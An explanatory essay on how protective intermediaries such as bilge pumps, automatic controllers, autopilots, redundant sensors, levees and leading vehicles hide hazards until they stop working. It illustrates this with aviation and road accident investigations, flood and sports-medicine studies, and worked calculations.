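# Hazards hidden by an intermediary and exposed when it withdraws

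## What it means to hide a hazard from someone else

A person or a machine can protect others from a danger so smoothly that they never learn the danger exists. If the protection then stops suddenly, they face the full danger unprepared. This happens in cockpits, on roads, in computer memory and in offices. An everyday example is the automatic bilge pump on a small boat.

The bilge is the lowest space inside a hull, where water collects. An automatic pump starts when it senses water and stops when the water has gone. If the hull has a slow leak, the pump keeps the bilge dry, and an owner who lifts the floorboards sees what the owner of a watertight boat would see. BoatUS's *How To Monitor Your Bilge Pump*, a guide for American boat owners, prompts people who always find a dry bilge to consider whether the hull is sound or the pump has been running. Sailors with hand pumps used to count their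 strokes, so they knew how much water was coming in, but automatic pumps ended that habit. The insurance claim files behind BoatUS's *Bilge Pump Capacity* include many sinkings in which the owner had ignored, for weeks or months, a pump that was cycling more and more often, and others in which the pump ran continuously until the battery was flat. They also include boats saved by a pump that kept up with a small leak until somebody fixed it.

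The pump works by feedback control, in which a device measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference, and measures again. According to a manual from the pump manufacturer Rule (2025), the pump turns on for a second every two and a half minutes and measures the load on its impeller, the spinning part that pushes the water. If there is water, the pump runs until the water is gone, then goes back to checking. Good feedback control keeps the quantity near its target whatever is disturbing it, so an observer who watches only that quantity learns very little about the disturbance. The evidence of the disturbance is in the correction effort, which is how much the device is doing to keep the quantity near its target. On a boat, that is the share of the time the pump spends running.

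A dry bilge can hide how close a pump is to its limit. Suppose a leak lets in 150 gallons an hour and the pump is rated at 500. At its rated capacity, the pump would run 30 percent of the time. But low voltage, the height of the lift and a rough hose all reduce its actual output, and BoatUS would not be surprised to see a 500-gallon pump take 90 seconds to clear five gallons, or 200 gallons an hour. At that rate, the pump runs 75 percent of the time. The bilge is dry in both cases, but in the second the leak has to grow by only a third to bring the pump to saturation, the point at which it has no further capacity to compensate.

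### Three roles and three conditions

The leak is the hazard, a condition that can cause harm if nothing counters it. The pump is the intermediary, an agent, human or machine, whose behaviour stands between the hazard and another party. The owner is the exposed party, who meets the hazard once the intermediary stops. Masking means hiding the signs of a hazard from the exposed party while the hazard remains. Withdrawal means that the intermediary stops acting, whether by choice, by design, through overload or through failure. The pump withdraws when its battery goes flat, and also when the owner switches it off for the winter.

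For the failure to occur, the hazard must persist while the intermediary acts, its signs must not reach the exposed party, and the intermediary must be able to stop faster than the exposed party can adapt. Adapting includes noticing a change, working out what it is, and responding usefully. A boat's pump can stop in an instant, and the result depends on how quickly the leak does damage and how quickly the owner finds out. A leak that would take a month to fill the hull is a nuisance to an owner who visits every weekend, but it may sink the boat of an owner who visits twice a year. The definition therefore applies to a particular combination of hazard, intermediary and exposed party, so it can fit one owner but not another.

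Once the leak is repaired, the boat no longer fits the definition, because losing the pump would expose no hazard. An owner who leaves the leak can still make the pump's work visible. BoatUS recommends a warning light that comes on with the pump and an electronic counter that records its cycles while nobody is aboard. The boat still depends on the pump, but the owner can see how much. American law requires similar measures on some vessels. The federal shipping rules in eCFR's *Flooding safety* require operators to monitor automatic bilge pumps for excessive running and to fit high-water alarms that are independent of the pump controls. Another rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Bilge high level alarms*, requires a visual indicator at the operating station that shows when an automatic pump is running. Monitoring the running time can give warning weeks before the high-water alarm, which sounds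 only once the pump can no longer keep up.

Displays that show how much an intermediary is correcting can also be uninformative. BoatUS warns that a light or counter is useless on a bilge pump that switches itself on at regular intervals to check for water, as Rule's does, presumably because every routine check registers as a cycle.

### Failures that look similar

Computer engineers have long had terms for part of this. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) defines a fault as an underlying defect that may or may not ever cause trouble. A fault is latent while it affects nothing and active when it produces errors, which the surrounding system may mask by correcting them. Whether a fault is latent or masked, the system looks healthy from outside, but nothing is countering a latent fault; the circumstances that would trigger it have not occurred.

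In the early 1970s, engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built a shared computer called MAXC around an unproven memory chip. As a precaution, they added circuits that corrected any single wrong bit in a word of memory and detected any two. No errors were ever reported, so the memory seemed reliable. When the same laboratory designed its next machine, the Alto, the engineers used the same chip but left out the error correction, keeping only a simple check that could detect an error. The Alto ran perfectly for several months. Then the laboratory installed a new text editor with a graphical display, and memory errors became frequent. Certain patterns of reading and writing caused errors in the chips, and the editor was the first Alto program to produce enough of those patterns. The engineers then found that MAXC's software had logged only the errors the circuits could not correct.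 When they logged the corrected errors too, they saw that MAXC's chips had also been failing occasionally.

The weakness was active but masked on MAXC, and latent on the Alto in its first months. A log of corrections would have revealed it on MAXC, but the Alto had no corrections to log, so only a harsher test could have revealed it there. Saltzer and Kaashoek conclude that a module that masks errors should always be able to report doing so, since persistent errors may otherwise be "accumulating but hidden". The masking and the withdrawal can also happen on different machines. The Alto's designers drew their confidence from MAXC and left its protection out of the Alto.

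Masking removes the evidence of a hazard, whereas over-trust in automation leads people to neglect evidence they still have. Bainbridge's paper on industrial control rooms, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes both. She argues that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is over-trust, and a more attentive operator would do better. She also observes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that even an operator watching the right dial would see no trend until the process is beyond control. Her remedy for camouflage is to have the automatic system itself watch for unusual movement in the process variables. Separately, she argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline in a computer's performance is hard to monitor. In practice, over-trust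 and masking occur together. The owners in the insurance files who ignored a pump's increasingly frequent cycling had some sign of the leak, but they had probably learned to neglect it after a long run of dry bilges.

Masking resembles distribution shift, a problem in machine learning, where a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The model's input distribution describes which kinds of input it receives and how often. Models tend to do well on inputs like their training examples and less predictably on others, so performance can drop when the distribution shifts, as when a camera system trained on summer roads meets snow. Write p(x) for how often the world produces an input x, and a(x) for the chance that a filter in front of the model lets x through. The model then receives inputs in proportion to a(x)p(x). Ordinary distribution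 shift is a change in p, whereas removing the filter leaves p as it was and raises a to 1 for every input. If 2 percent of the world's inputs would make the model fail and the filter stops all of them, tests run behind the filter show no failures, but the failure rate is 2 percent once the filter is gone. Those inputs could have been counted before they reached the filter, whereas the new inputs in an ordinary shift may not exist until the shift happens.

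Deliberate concealment differs from masking in purpose. A seller who paints over rotten planks wants to keep the buyer from knowing, and will resist an inspection. Masking requires no intent and is usually a by-product of useful work, as with the bilge pump, whose owner can wire in a counter without resistance. The distinction can blur when someone gains from not looking. Butler Lampson, one of the designers of MAXC and the Alto, suggested to Saltzer and Kaashoek a reason why personal computer makers often leave out memory checks: people blame the hardware vendor when a check reports trouble, but usually blame the software for an unexplained crash.

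### Two borderline cases: a levee and a painkiller

A levee is an earth bank that keeps a river off its flood plain. It is a doubtful intermediary because the bank itself hardly behaves, although the people who build and maintain it do. Still, it meets the three conditions fairly well. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, note that levees "filter" small floods and so change how likely people think a flood is. The American flood insurance programme treats land behind a levee as outside the flood plain if the levee can hold back the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Bigger floods remain possible, and the chance of at least one over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, even if the levee never fails below its design limit. The hazard therefore persists, although the levee has reduced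 it for small floods.

Ludy and Kondolf surveyed residents of a new subdivision in Stockton, California, much of it below sea level, and their results bear on whether the signs of a hazard reach the people exposed to it. Of the 114 households that gave usable replies, 59 percent rated their flood risk as low and 6 percent said they had none. Most thought a flood about as likely as a house fire, which has a 4 percent chance of happening over 30 years. The respondents were well educated, and none had ever been flooded at home. The risk was not hidden from everyone, since 35 percent rated theirs as medium or high. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the response rate was 23 percent and there was no check on nonrespondents. The condition about speed is the easiest to accept, because if the levee broke, water would arrive suddenly, as a wall, while buying insurance or raising a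 house takes far longer.

Researchers use the terms levee effect and safe development paradox for the wider pattern in which protection encourages building and complacency, and so raises the damage when a major flood comes. Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies and judged that 69.6 percent gave conclusive evidence of the effect, while 5.4 percent found it absent or mitigated. The larger figure is less certain than it looks. The reviewers argue that growth behind a levee cannot establish the effect without evidence of what residents believe and how they prepare, yet 42.9 percent of the studies looked only at exposure, meaning the people and property in the flood's path. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least seven of the studies counted as conclusive looked only at exposure. A levee can also mask a hazard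 and still be worthwhile. A study of the Mississippi system, reported in UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, found that levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them but still prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied.

Painkillers are a weaker example of hiding a hazard than their reputation suggests. An injured footballer who has an injection feels less pain and plays on, but the injury remains and its most useful sign is gone or faint. The International Federation of Sports Medicine forbids doctors to mask pain to return an athlete to sport where that risks aggravating the injury. Fernandes, Parekh and colleagues surveyed 1,207 retired players for *Intra-articular Injection Administration in UK Ex-professional Footballers During Their Playing Careers* (2020). Of these players, 44.5 percent had had knee injections, mostly of cortisone, an anti-inflammatory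 steroid. After adjustment for age, weight and serious knee injury, the injected players had 1.81 times the odds of knee pain in later life and 2.21 times the odds of a knee replacement, and the odds rose with the number of injections. Thanoon, Espahbodi and colleagues found a similar association for the foot and ankle, with an odds ratio of 2.62, in *Injury and local injection and the risk of foot/ankle osteoarthritis* (2025).

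Neither study can show that masking did the harm. Players with worse injuries probably had more injections, as both sets of authors acknowledge, and repeated cortisone may damage cartilage directly. Fernandes and colleagues also found no clear link with arthritis visible on X-rays, though only 470 players were X-rayed.

Doctors may still detect a dangerous condition after a drug has dulled the pain it causes. Surgeons long withheld opioids from patients with acute abdominal pain, for fear of hiding a condition that needed an operation. Cochrane's *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain*, a review of eight randomised trials, found that the drugs did not increase errors in diagnosis or treatment decisions. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in Relias Media's *Opioids for Acute Abdominal Pain*, found that opioids may change what a doctor feels and sees on examination without significantly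 increasing mistakes in care. The doctors still found the hazard by other signs, so masking has to be shown in each case and cannot be inferred from the loss of one sign.

The painkiller case differs most from the pattern in speed, because it lacks the sudden exposure that sinks the boat or floods the house. The drug wears off over hours or longer, and the injected footballer can rest when the pain returns. Any damage comes mostly from playing on while the pain is masked, and very little of it happens when the drug wears off.

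### Four ways of masking

An intermediary can hide a hazard by counteracting its effects, as the bilge pump and MAXC's circuits do, and as an autopilot does when it steers against a failing engine. It can also hide a hazard by blocking the view, without acting against the hazard. For example, a car can hide a stopped truck from the driver behind until the car changes lanes, a manoeuvre road-safety engineers call a cut-out.

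A filter can change what a downstream system receives, as when a levee holds back floods or a guardrail blocks harmful inputs to a language model. A filter can also act on what a system does. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A safety filter, which some of the literature calls a shield, blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, so the program may never receive the bad reward that would have taught it to avoid them.

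In human correction, staff fix a machine's errors before anyone counts them. Their managers see the combined result of staff and machine, and can easily mistake it for how well the machine would do without the staff.

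## Automatic control that compensates for a fault

An automatic controller hides a slow fault by compensating for it. As the fault grows, the controller makes larger corrections and the controlled quantity still looks normal, just as a pump can keep a leaking boat's bilge dry. Eventually the controller may saturate, meaning it can correct no further, and the quantity then drifts away from normal. Or the controller may disconnect before that point, which removes the whole correction at once.

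Bainbridge contrasted the failures that automatic control camouflages with sudden breakdowns, which are relatively easy to identify. A feedback controller takes time to respond, so a large, abrupt fault visibly disturbs the output before the correction builds up. When a fault grows slowly, the controller can offset each small increase as it occurs.

Some controllers hide a fault more completely than others. A proportional controller sets its correction in proportion to the deviation from the target, so it can keep correcting only while some deviation remains, and a growing fault still shows up as a small, growing deviation. Many controllers add integral action, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as any deviation remains. Engineers use it because it brings the quantity back almost exactly to its target, but this also removes the small deviation that might have warned an operator.

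### A tank with a growing leak

Suppose users draw 20 litres a second from a water tank, and a controller keeps the level constant by adjusting the inflow, which is normally also 20 litres a second and can rise to 50. A leak opens and grows by 0.1 litres a second each minute. After t minutes the controller is letting in 20 + 0.1t litres a second, and the level is still normal. The controller saturates when the inflow reaches 50 litres a second, which takes (50 − 20) / 0.1 = 300 minutes, so the level gauge shows no sign of the leak for five hours.

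Suppose the controller then fails and the inflow drops back to 20 litres a second. If the tank can safely lose one metre of depth, or 10,000 litres, the leak, now 30 litres a second, would drain that much in about 5.6 minutes. If someone had found the leak when it was 5 litres a second, 50 minutes after it opened, the same controller failure would have left about 33 minutes.

| Minutes since the leak opened | Leak (litres/s) | Inflow (litres/s) | Level | Minutes to lose one metre if inflow drops to 20 litres/s |
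|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 25 | Normal | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | Normal | 17 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | Normal | 8.3 |
| 300 | 30 | 50 | Normal | 5.6 |

These times are for a leak that stops growing when the inflow drops. If it kept growing, the 33 minutes would fall to about 26, and the 5.6 minutes would hardly change.

In this example, the tank drains much more slowly when the controller saturates than when it is disconnected. If the controller stays on at its maximum, the shortfall starts at zero and grows only as fast as the leak does. The tank loses 3t² litres in the t minutes after saturation, so the level falls 3 centimetres in the first ten minutes and takes about 58 minutes to fall a metre. An operator who noticed the falling level, suspected the controller and switched it off would cut the time to fall a metre to about five minutes.

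The leak shows in the inflow long before it shows in the level. After 50 minutes, the inflow is already a quarter above normal. This rise is easy to see only because the users' demand is constant. If demand varied by 5 litres a second over the day, an inflow of 25 litres a second would look like a busy hour, and the operator would have to compare the inflow with a meter on the outlet to detect the leak.

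### A failed engine on China Airlines 006

An autopilot that keeps an aircraft level when an engine fails works much like the tank's controller. It turns the pilots' control wheel, which moves panels on the wings to roll the aircraft, and the wheel's angle shows how much it is correcting. On 19 February 1985, the outermost right-hand engine of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The imbalance in thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot turned the wheel to the left to hold it level. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986), the American accident investigators' report, includes recorder data showing the wheel at about 7° at 10:12:30, about 20° some 35 seconds later, and 22.9°, the autopilot's limit, at 10:13:43. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, which could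 have countered the imbalance more efficiently, and a given wheel angle had less effect as the aircraft slowed.

Until saturation, the aircraft flew almost level, and its heading changed by only about 4° in three minutes. Then it began to roll to the right, reaching 23° of bank by 10:14:33. At 10:14:50, with the bank at 64°, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, and he did not stabilise it until about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

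The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot hid how close it was to its limit. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the coming loss of control and that the captain had relied on it too much. The timings support both conclusions. Before saturation, only the wheel showed the imbalance worsening, and the captain was not holding it or including it in his usual scan of the cockpit. For most of the minute after saturation, however, the attitude indicator, which displays bank and pitch, showed a growing bank while the captain concentrated on the airspeed indicator beside it.

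Boeing's training manual told pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred. The rudder would then have carried most of the load, which would have restored the autopilot's margin.

### A stuck thrust lever on Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 left Jakarta for Pontianak and crashed into the Java Sea about five minutes later, killing all 62 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, published its final report in November 2022. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, quotes and analyses the report at length in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022).

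The 737 has a thrust lever for each engine, and its autothrottle moves both levers to hold the speed and climb the pilots have selected. During the climb the autothrottle had to reduce power, but a mechanical fault, either friction or binding, kept the right lever where it was. According to the investigators' findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021*, the autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever further back. The right engine then produced much more thrust than the left.

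At 14:38:42 the autothrottle began moving the left lever back to compensate for the stuck one. The resulting difference in thrust was a second hazard because it tended to roll the aircraft to the left. The autopilot, which the crew had set to turn right, countered the roll, and so masked the hazard, by turning the control wheel further to the right. At 14:39:40 the wheel was about 19° to the right and the aircraft was banked 15° to the right, much as a crew that had selected a right turn would expect. As the left lever kept moving, the imbalance became too large for the autopilot to counter, and the aircraft began rolling left with the wheel still turned to the right. By 14:40:05 the autopilot had disconnected and the aircraft was rolling past 45° to the left.

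Boeing had already designed a protection against this. The autothrottle computer included a cruise thrust split monitor, which was supposed to disconnect the autothrottle when the engines' thrust differed and the autopilot was compensating with heavy use of the spoilers, panels on top of the wings that assist a roll. American regulators had ordered airlines to fit improved autothrottle computers to this generation of 737s from 2001, because split thrust levers had been causing excessive banks.

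On the accident flight, all the conditions for disconnecting the autothrottle were present at 14:39:40, but it stayed on until 14:40:10, five seconds after the autopilot disconnected. KNKT attributed the delay to a signal that understated the spoilers' angle. Lemme blames a misadjusted sensor, but KNKT could not determine the cause and also listed a misadjusted actuator and a damaged linkage as possibilities. Sriwijaya had never checked the sensor's adjustment on this aircraft because nothing had happened that required a check.

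Lemme argues that a timely disconnection would have prevented the accident. It would have stopped the left lever from moving further while the autopilot still had some control left, though it would not have freed the right lever. The recorded bank supports him, since the aircraft was still tilting the way the crew wanted at 14:39:40.

The flight data also suggest that the delay was not due to chance. The aircraft had a similar split on 15 March 2020, and on both flights the autothrottle disconnected when the wheel moved past the furthest position the autopilot could command. With the spoiler signal reading low, the monitor probably could not act until a pilot turned the wheel by hand, so it was effectively not working while the autopilot was flying, which was when the crew needed it.

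When the bank became steep, an automatic voice called out "BANK ANGLE". The captain, who had nearly 18,000 flying hours, briefly operated a trim switch, which disconnected the autopilot and let the wheel return to centre. He then turned the wheel left, increasing the left bank to about 90°. According to KNKT, he may have assumed that the aircraft was banking too far right, because the wheel had been turned right during an intended right turn. He could see the wheel's position, but it could mean either a right turn or a correction against a left roll, and only the attitude display could have shown him which. He soon turned the wheel back to the right, but the aircraft was now diving and gaining speed, and the autothrottle reduced the left engine's power still further in response. The aircraft hit the sea about 23 seconds after the dive began.

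Satcom Guru lists seven earlier splits between the levers, which investigators found in flight data going back to 2013. In five of them, the right lever freed itself without any action by the pilots, who never knew it had stuck. On the March 2020 flight, the first officer was flying and the same captain was monitoring. When the aircraft would not turn right, the first officer disengaged the autopilot and turned by hand. The captain then realised that the left lever was at idle. On 7 January 2021, two days before the accident, a crew noticed uneven fuel use and then the uneven levers. They matched the levers by hand and switched the autothrottle back on. Neither crew reported the fault.

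Other clues did not lead the engineers to the lever. Pilots had logged 65 problems with the autothrottle since 2013, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). Most reported that it would not engage, disconnected in flight or did not work, and none mentioned split levers. Cleaning electrical contacts accounted for 48 percent of the repairs. Engineers then ran the system's built-in test and stopped looking when it showed no faults. The test checked the electronics on the ground, so it was unlikely to reveal friction in a mechanical linkage. The airline was also allowed to fly the aircraft with the autothrottle out of use, since pilots can move the levers themselves.

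KNKT concluded that the crew had had enough time to notice the levers and the change in flight path, and it suggested that complacency about automation had reduced their monitoring. This over-trust probably contributed, because the engine gauges and levers were in view throughout. But pilots in simulations that investigators ran in Jakarta and Las Vegas also failed to notice the split levers until they scanned the engine instruments, so one crew's inattention is not the whole explanation. Pilots have little reason to look at the levers when the aircraft seems to be climbing and turning as selected.

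### A failed sensor on Malaysia Airlines 124

Redundancy also hides faults. A redundant system has spare parts, stops using any part that fails, and carries on with the rest. Its correction effort goes up by a step each time a part fails, rather than rising smoothly as the tank's inflow does. The output can look the same with one or two failed parts as with none.

The Boeing 777 has a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and sends the results to the autopilot and flight computers. It contains six accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, along with six gyroscopes and four processors. Its designers wanted airlines to be able to postpone the repair of a failed part, which saves money and keeps aircraft on schedule. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), a report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes one such unit on a Malaysia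 Airlines aircraft, whose fifth accelerometer failed on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one could still produce high false readings. The unit stopped using it, and the aircraft kept flying for four years.

On 1 August 2005, as Flight 124 climbed away from Perth, the sixth accelerometer failed. The software excluded it and, because of a programming error, began using the fifth again. The flight computers received false acceleration readings, and the nose pitched up. The aircraft climbed from about 38,000 feet to 41,000 while its indicated speed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot, regained control by hand and returned safely to Perth.

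The unit still had good accelerometers, so this was not saturation. Excluding the fifth accelerometer was the protection, and the software withdrew it without warning. The unit's software restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's electrical power off and on. When it restarted, it did not check the aircraft's maintenance computer, which still had a record that the accelerometer had failed.

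The MAXC computer's software had logged none of the errors that the circuits corrected. The 777's maintenance computer did log a message for the failed accelerometer, but the message meant only that something inside the unit had failed. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, and neither produced a new message, so an engineer reading the log could not tell one failure from three. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to remove a unit showing only this message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". A status message in the cockpit would have required a repair within three days, but the unit produced one only when the sixth accelerometer failed, about a second before the aircraft pitched up.

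The software also masked an error of its own. The programming error had been present in every version, but in version 3 other functions suppressed its effect. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error. Certification tests had missed it because none combined a failure that produced high readings, a restart and then another large failure. Four weeks after the incident, American regulators ordered airlines to install version 3, which hid the error again. Version 8, which removed it, followed in November.

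The incident could have been worse, but the flight computers compared the faulty readings with those from an independent backup unit and limited the effect of the difference. Boeing had kept this function even though its analysis suggested that such false readings could not occur. The faulty unit's manufacturer searched its records and found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, none with reports of false output. Leaving a failed sensor in place was therefore usually harmless, which probably made the rare dangerous combination harder to anticipate.

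### Do pilots notice a fault sooner when they fly by hand?

The NTSB believed that the China Airlines captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand. It could not test this from the accident, because there was no comparable flight without the autopilot. Earlier experiments had mixed results. People who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched, but in some simulators of large jets, passive monitors noticed deviations from the flight path sooner, possibly because they had less to do.

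In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested 20 professional pilots at Delft University of Technology in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual faults, once with the autopilot on and once while flying by hand. The researchers varied the order of the flights and mixed in four others, some with different faults or none. They told the pilots the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism and asked them to call out anything unusual.

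In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The autopilot countered the roll by gradually turning the control wheel 30° to the right. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft would lose speed and enter a spin after 72 seconds. In the other scenario, ice built up and made the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward. The column would reach its limit after 92 seconds, and the aircraft would then stall. The simulator's controls were back-driven: they moved with the autopilot's inputs, so a pilot could see or feel it correcting. Most aircraft have such controls, but newer models are moving to electronic controls that stay still while the autopilot works.

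Pilots noticed the engine failure about as quickly with the autopilot on (20.4 seconds on average) as when flying by hand (20.75 seconds, p = 0.888). The engine's pressure reading started to fall as soon as the fault began, and with the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots noticed that first. Another five first noticed the falling airspeed. None named the movement of the controls as their first clue, although 13 had their hands on them. The autopilot could hide the roll, but it didn't affect the engine gauge, which the pilots were free to look at.

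The icing gave no such indication on the instruments. Pilots noticed it after an average of 77.7 seconds with the autopilot on and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand. The p value was 0.058, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time if the mode of flight had no effect. This is just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05, though they describe the result as marginally significant.

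The difference in late detections was more striking than the difference in averages. With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Even this difference is not decisive in so small a group. Because the same pilots flew in both conditions, the result of an exact paired test depends on whether the two who were late by hand were also late on autopilot. The p value is about 0.03 if both were and about 0.11 if neither was.

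Keeping their hands on the column seems to have helped pilots a good deal in noticing the icing. The 13 who did so while the autopilot was flying noticed it 23 seconds earlier on average than the other seven. Only two of the 13 were late, compared with six of the seven. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to hold the column and quicker to spot trouble. Noticing the movement was also not enough to identify the cause. Many pilots diagnosed a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim system or a shift in the cargo or passengers, and only six suggested ice.

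The two pilots who were late while flying by hand had no autopilot to mask the ice, which makes it harder to blame automation for the masking. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots were pushing the column forward or trimming the nose down without being aware of it. If so, each pilot was both the intermediary and the exposed party. They did what the autopilot did in the other flights, keeping the pitch normal with more and more correction, and they learned of the hazard only when the correction no longer worked.

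Bainbridge expected people in manual control to notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of the task. Most of the Delft pilots did, so flying by hand probably helps when the instruments don't show the fault. But a person can also correct for a fault out of habit, and the correction then gives no more warning than a control column that moves while nobody is holding it. Switching off the autopilot therefore reveals the fault only if the pilot who takes over pays attention to the effort of compensating for it.

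The evidence for unconscious correction is thin. The researchers inferred it from two pilots who noticed the fault only at the stall. But they also list the need for repeated nose-down trimming as the first clue for all 20 pilots flying by hand, which is hard to reconcile with those two late detections. The pilots were also flying an unfamiliar aircraft and were probably more watchful than on an ordinary flight. A jet airliner would usually have given an alert for faults like these.

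Some of the pilots who suspected a problem while flying by hand stopped trimming and took all force off the column to see what the aircraft did on its own.

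## A leading vehicle that blocks the view of an obstacle

If a truck has stopped further up the lane, the vehicle in between hides it from the driver behind until the view clears. The driver has no check comparable to a pilot's letting go of the controls, because blocking the view involves no correction effort that could be measured.

In a cut-out, the leader is the intermediary, and its lane change is the withdrawal. The leader's driver need not know that anyone is behind. A skilled driver can make matters worse by swerving at the last possible moment, which avoids the obstacle but leaves the follower with the least room.

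### Why a normal following gap can be too short

Drivers usually choose a gap that suits the speed of the vehicle ahead. This works well if the leader brakes, because the follower can also use the distance the leader takes to stop. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap has to cover only the delay before the follower's brakes take hold. But if the leader swerves around a stopped truck, the follower no longer has that extra distance and needs a full stopping distance to avoid the truck.

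Adaptive cruise control can also make the car speed up towards the obstacle. The system keeps a set time gap behind a slower vehicle and returns to the driver's chosen speed when it detects no vehicle ahead, which happens if the leader leaves the lane and the system has not yet recognised the obstacle.

Stationary obstacles are hard for these systems to recognise even when no leading vehicle blocks the view. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up bridges and other fixed structures, which can look like stopped vehicles. Braking hard for a bridge would be dangerous, so manufacturers may delay or withhold automatic braking when only the radar has detected something stationary.

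### The Culver City crash

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was travelling in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A fire crew attending an earlier crash had parked a truck diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing.

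NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last 15 seconds before a Tesla hit a stationary fire truck. From seven to four seconds before impact, the Tesla was travelling at a steady 21 mph behind a large SUV or pickup. The lead vehicle was slowing, and the gap shrank from 148 feet to 108 (45 metres to 33). Between four and three seconds before impact, the lead vehicle moved right to go round the fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated the car towards its set speed of 80 mph. The system first detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. The automatic emergency brakes did not activate, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

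The acceleration more than doubled the car's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. If the car had not accelerated and nobody had braked, it would have hit the truck at 21 mph.

The driver told investigators that he noticed the large vehicle changing lanes but did not see the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or something similar. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. At that speed, the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel before it gave a warning. Above 45 mph, Tesla allowed two minutes on an open road but three behind another vehicle, even though a leading vehicle can hide what lies beyond it.

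The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention, his over-reliance on Autopilot, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that let him disengage from driving. Tesla's manual included a warning about this situation, in which a vehicle moves out of the way and leaves a stationary one ahead, though it stressed speeds above 50 mph. Tesla responded that its data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance (Fortune, 2019). Even if that is true on average, cut-outs are too uncommon to affect the average much, so it is weak evidence about their safety.

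### How much room a careful driver needs

Judging whether the fire truck appeared too late for anyone to stop requires a standard of reasonable driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) provides one. It covers the approval of cars that can keep to a motorway lane with the system, rather than the driver, in primary control. An annex describes a "competent and careful" human driver, whose simulated performance helps regulators decide which collisions the system should be able to prevent.

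In a cut-out, this reference driver starts to react when the centre of the leading vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane, since smaller movements are normal wandering. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver does not steer to avoid the obstacle.

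The stopping distance follows from these figures. At a speed of v metres per second, the car covers 1.15v metres before the brakes begin to act. While the braking builds up, it averages half its full strength, which costs about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds at the original speed. Full braking then takes v² / (2 × 7.6) metres. The total is

d = 1.45v + v² / 15.2

This distance is about ten centimetres too long, because the car is already slowing a little as the braking builds up. Dividing it by v gives the distance in seconds of travel, 1.45 + v / 15.2, which rises with speed. The same gap in seconds can therefore be generous in slow traffic and too short on a motorway.

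| Speed | Stopping distance | Seconds of travel at that speed | Length of a two-second gap | Further room needed beyond the leader's rear bumper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 mph (34 km/h) | 19 m | 2.1 | 19 m | Under 1 m |
| 60 km/h | 42 m | 2.5 | 33 m | 9 m |
| 90 km/h | 77 m | 3.1 | 50 m | 27 m |
| 130 km/h | 138 m | 3.8 | 72 m | 66 m |

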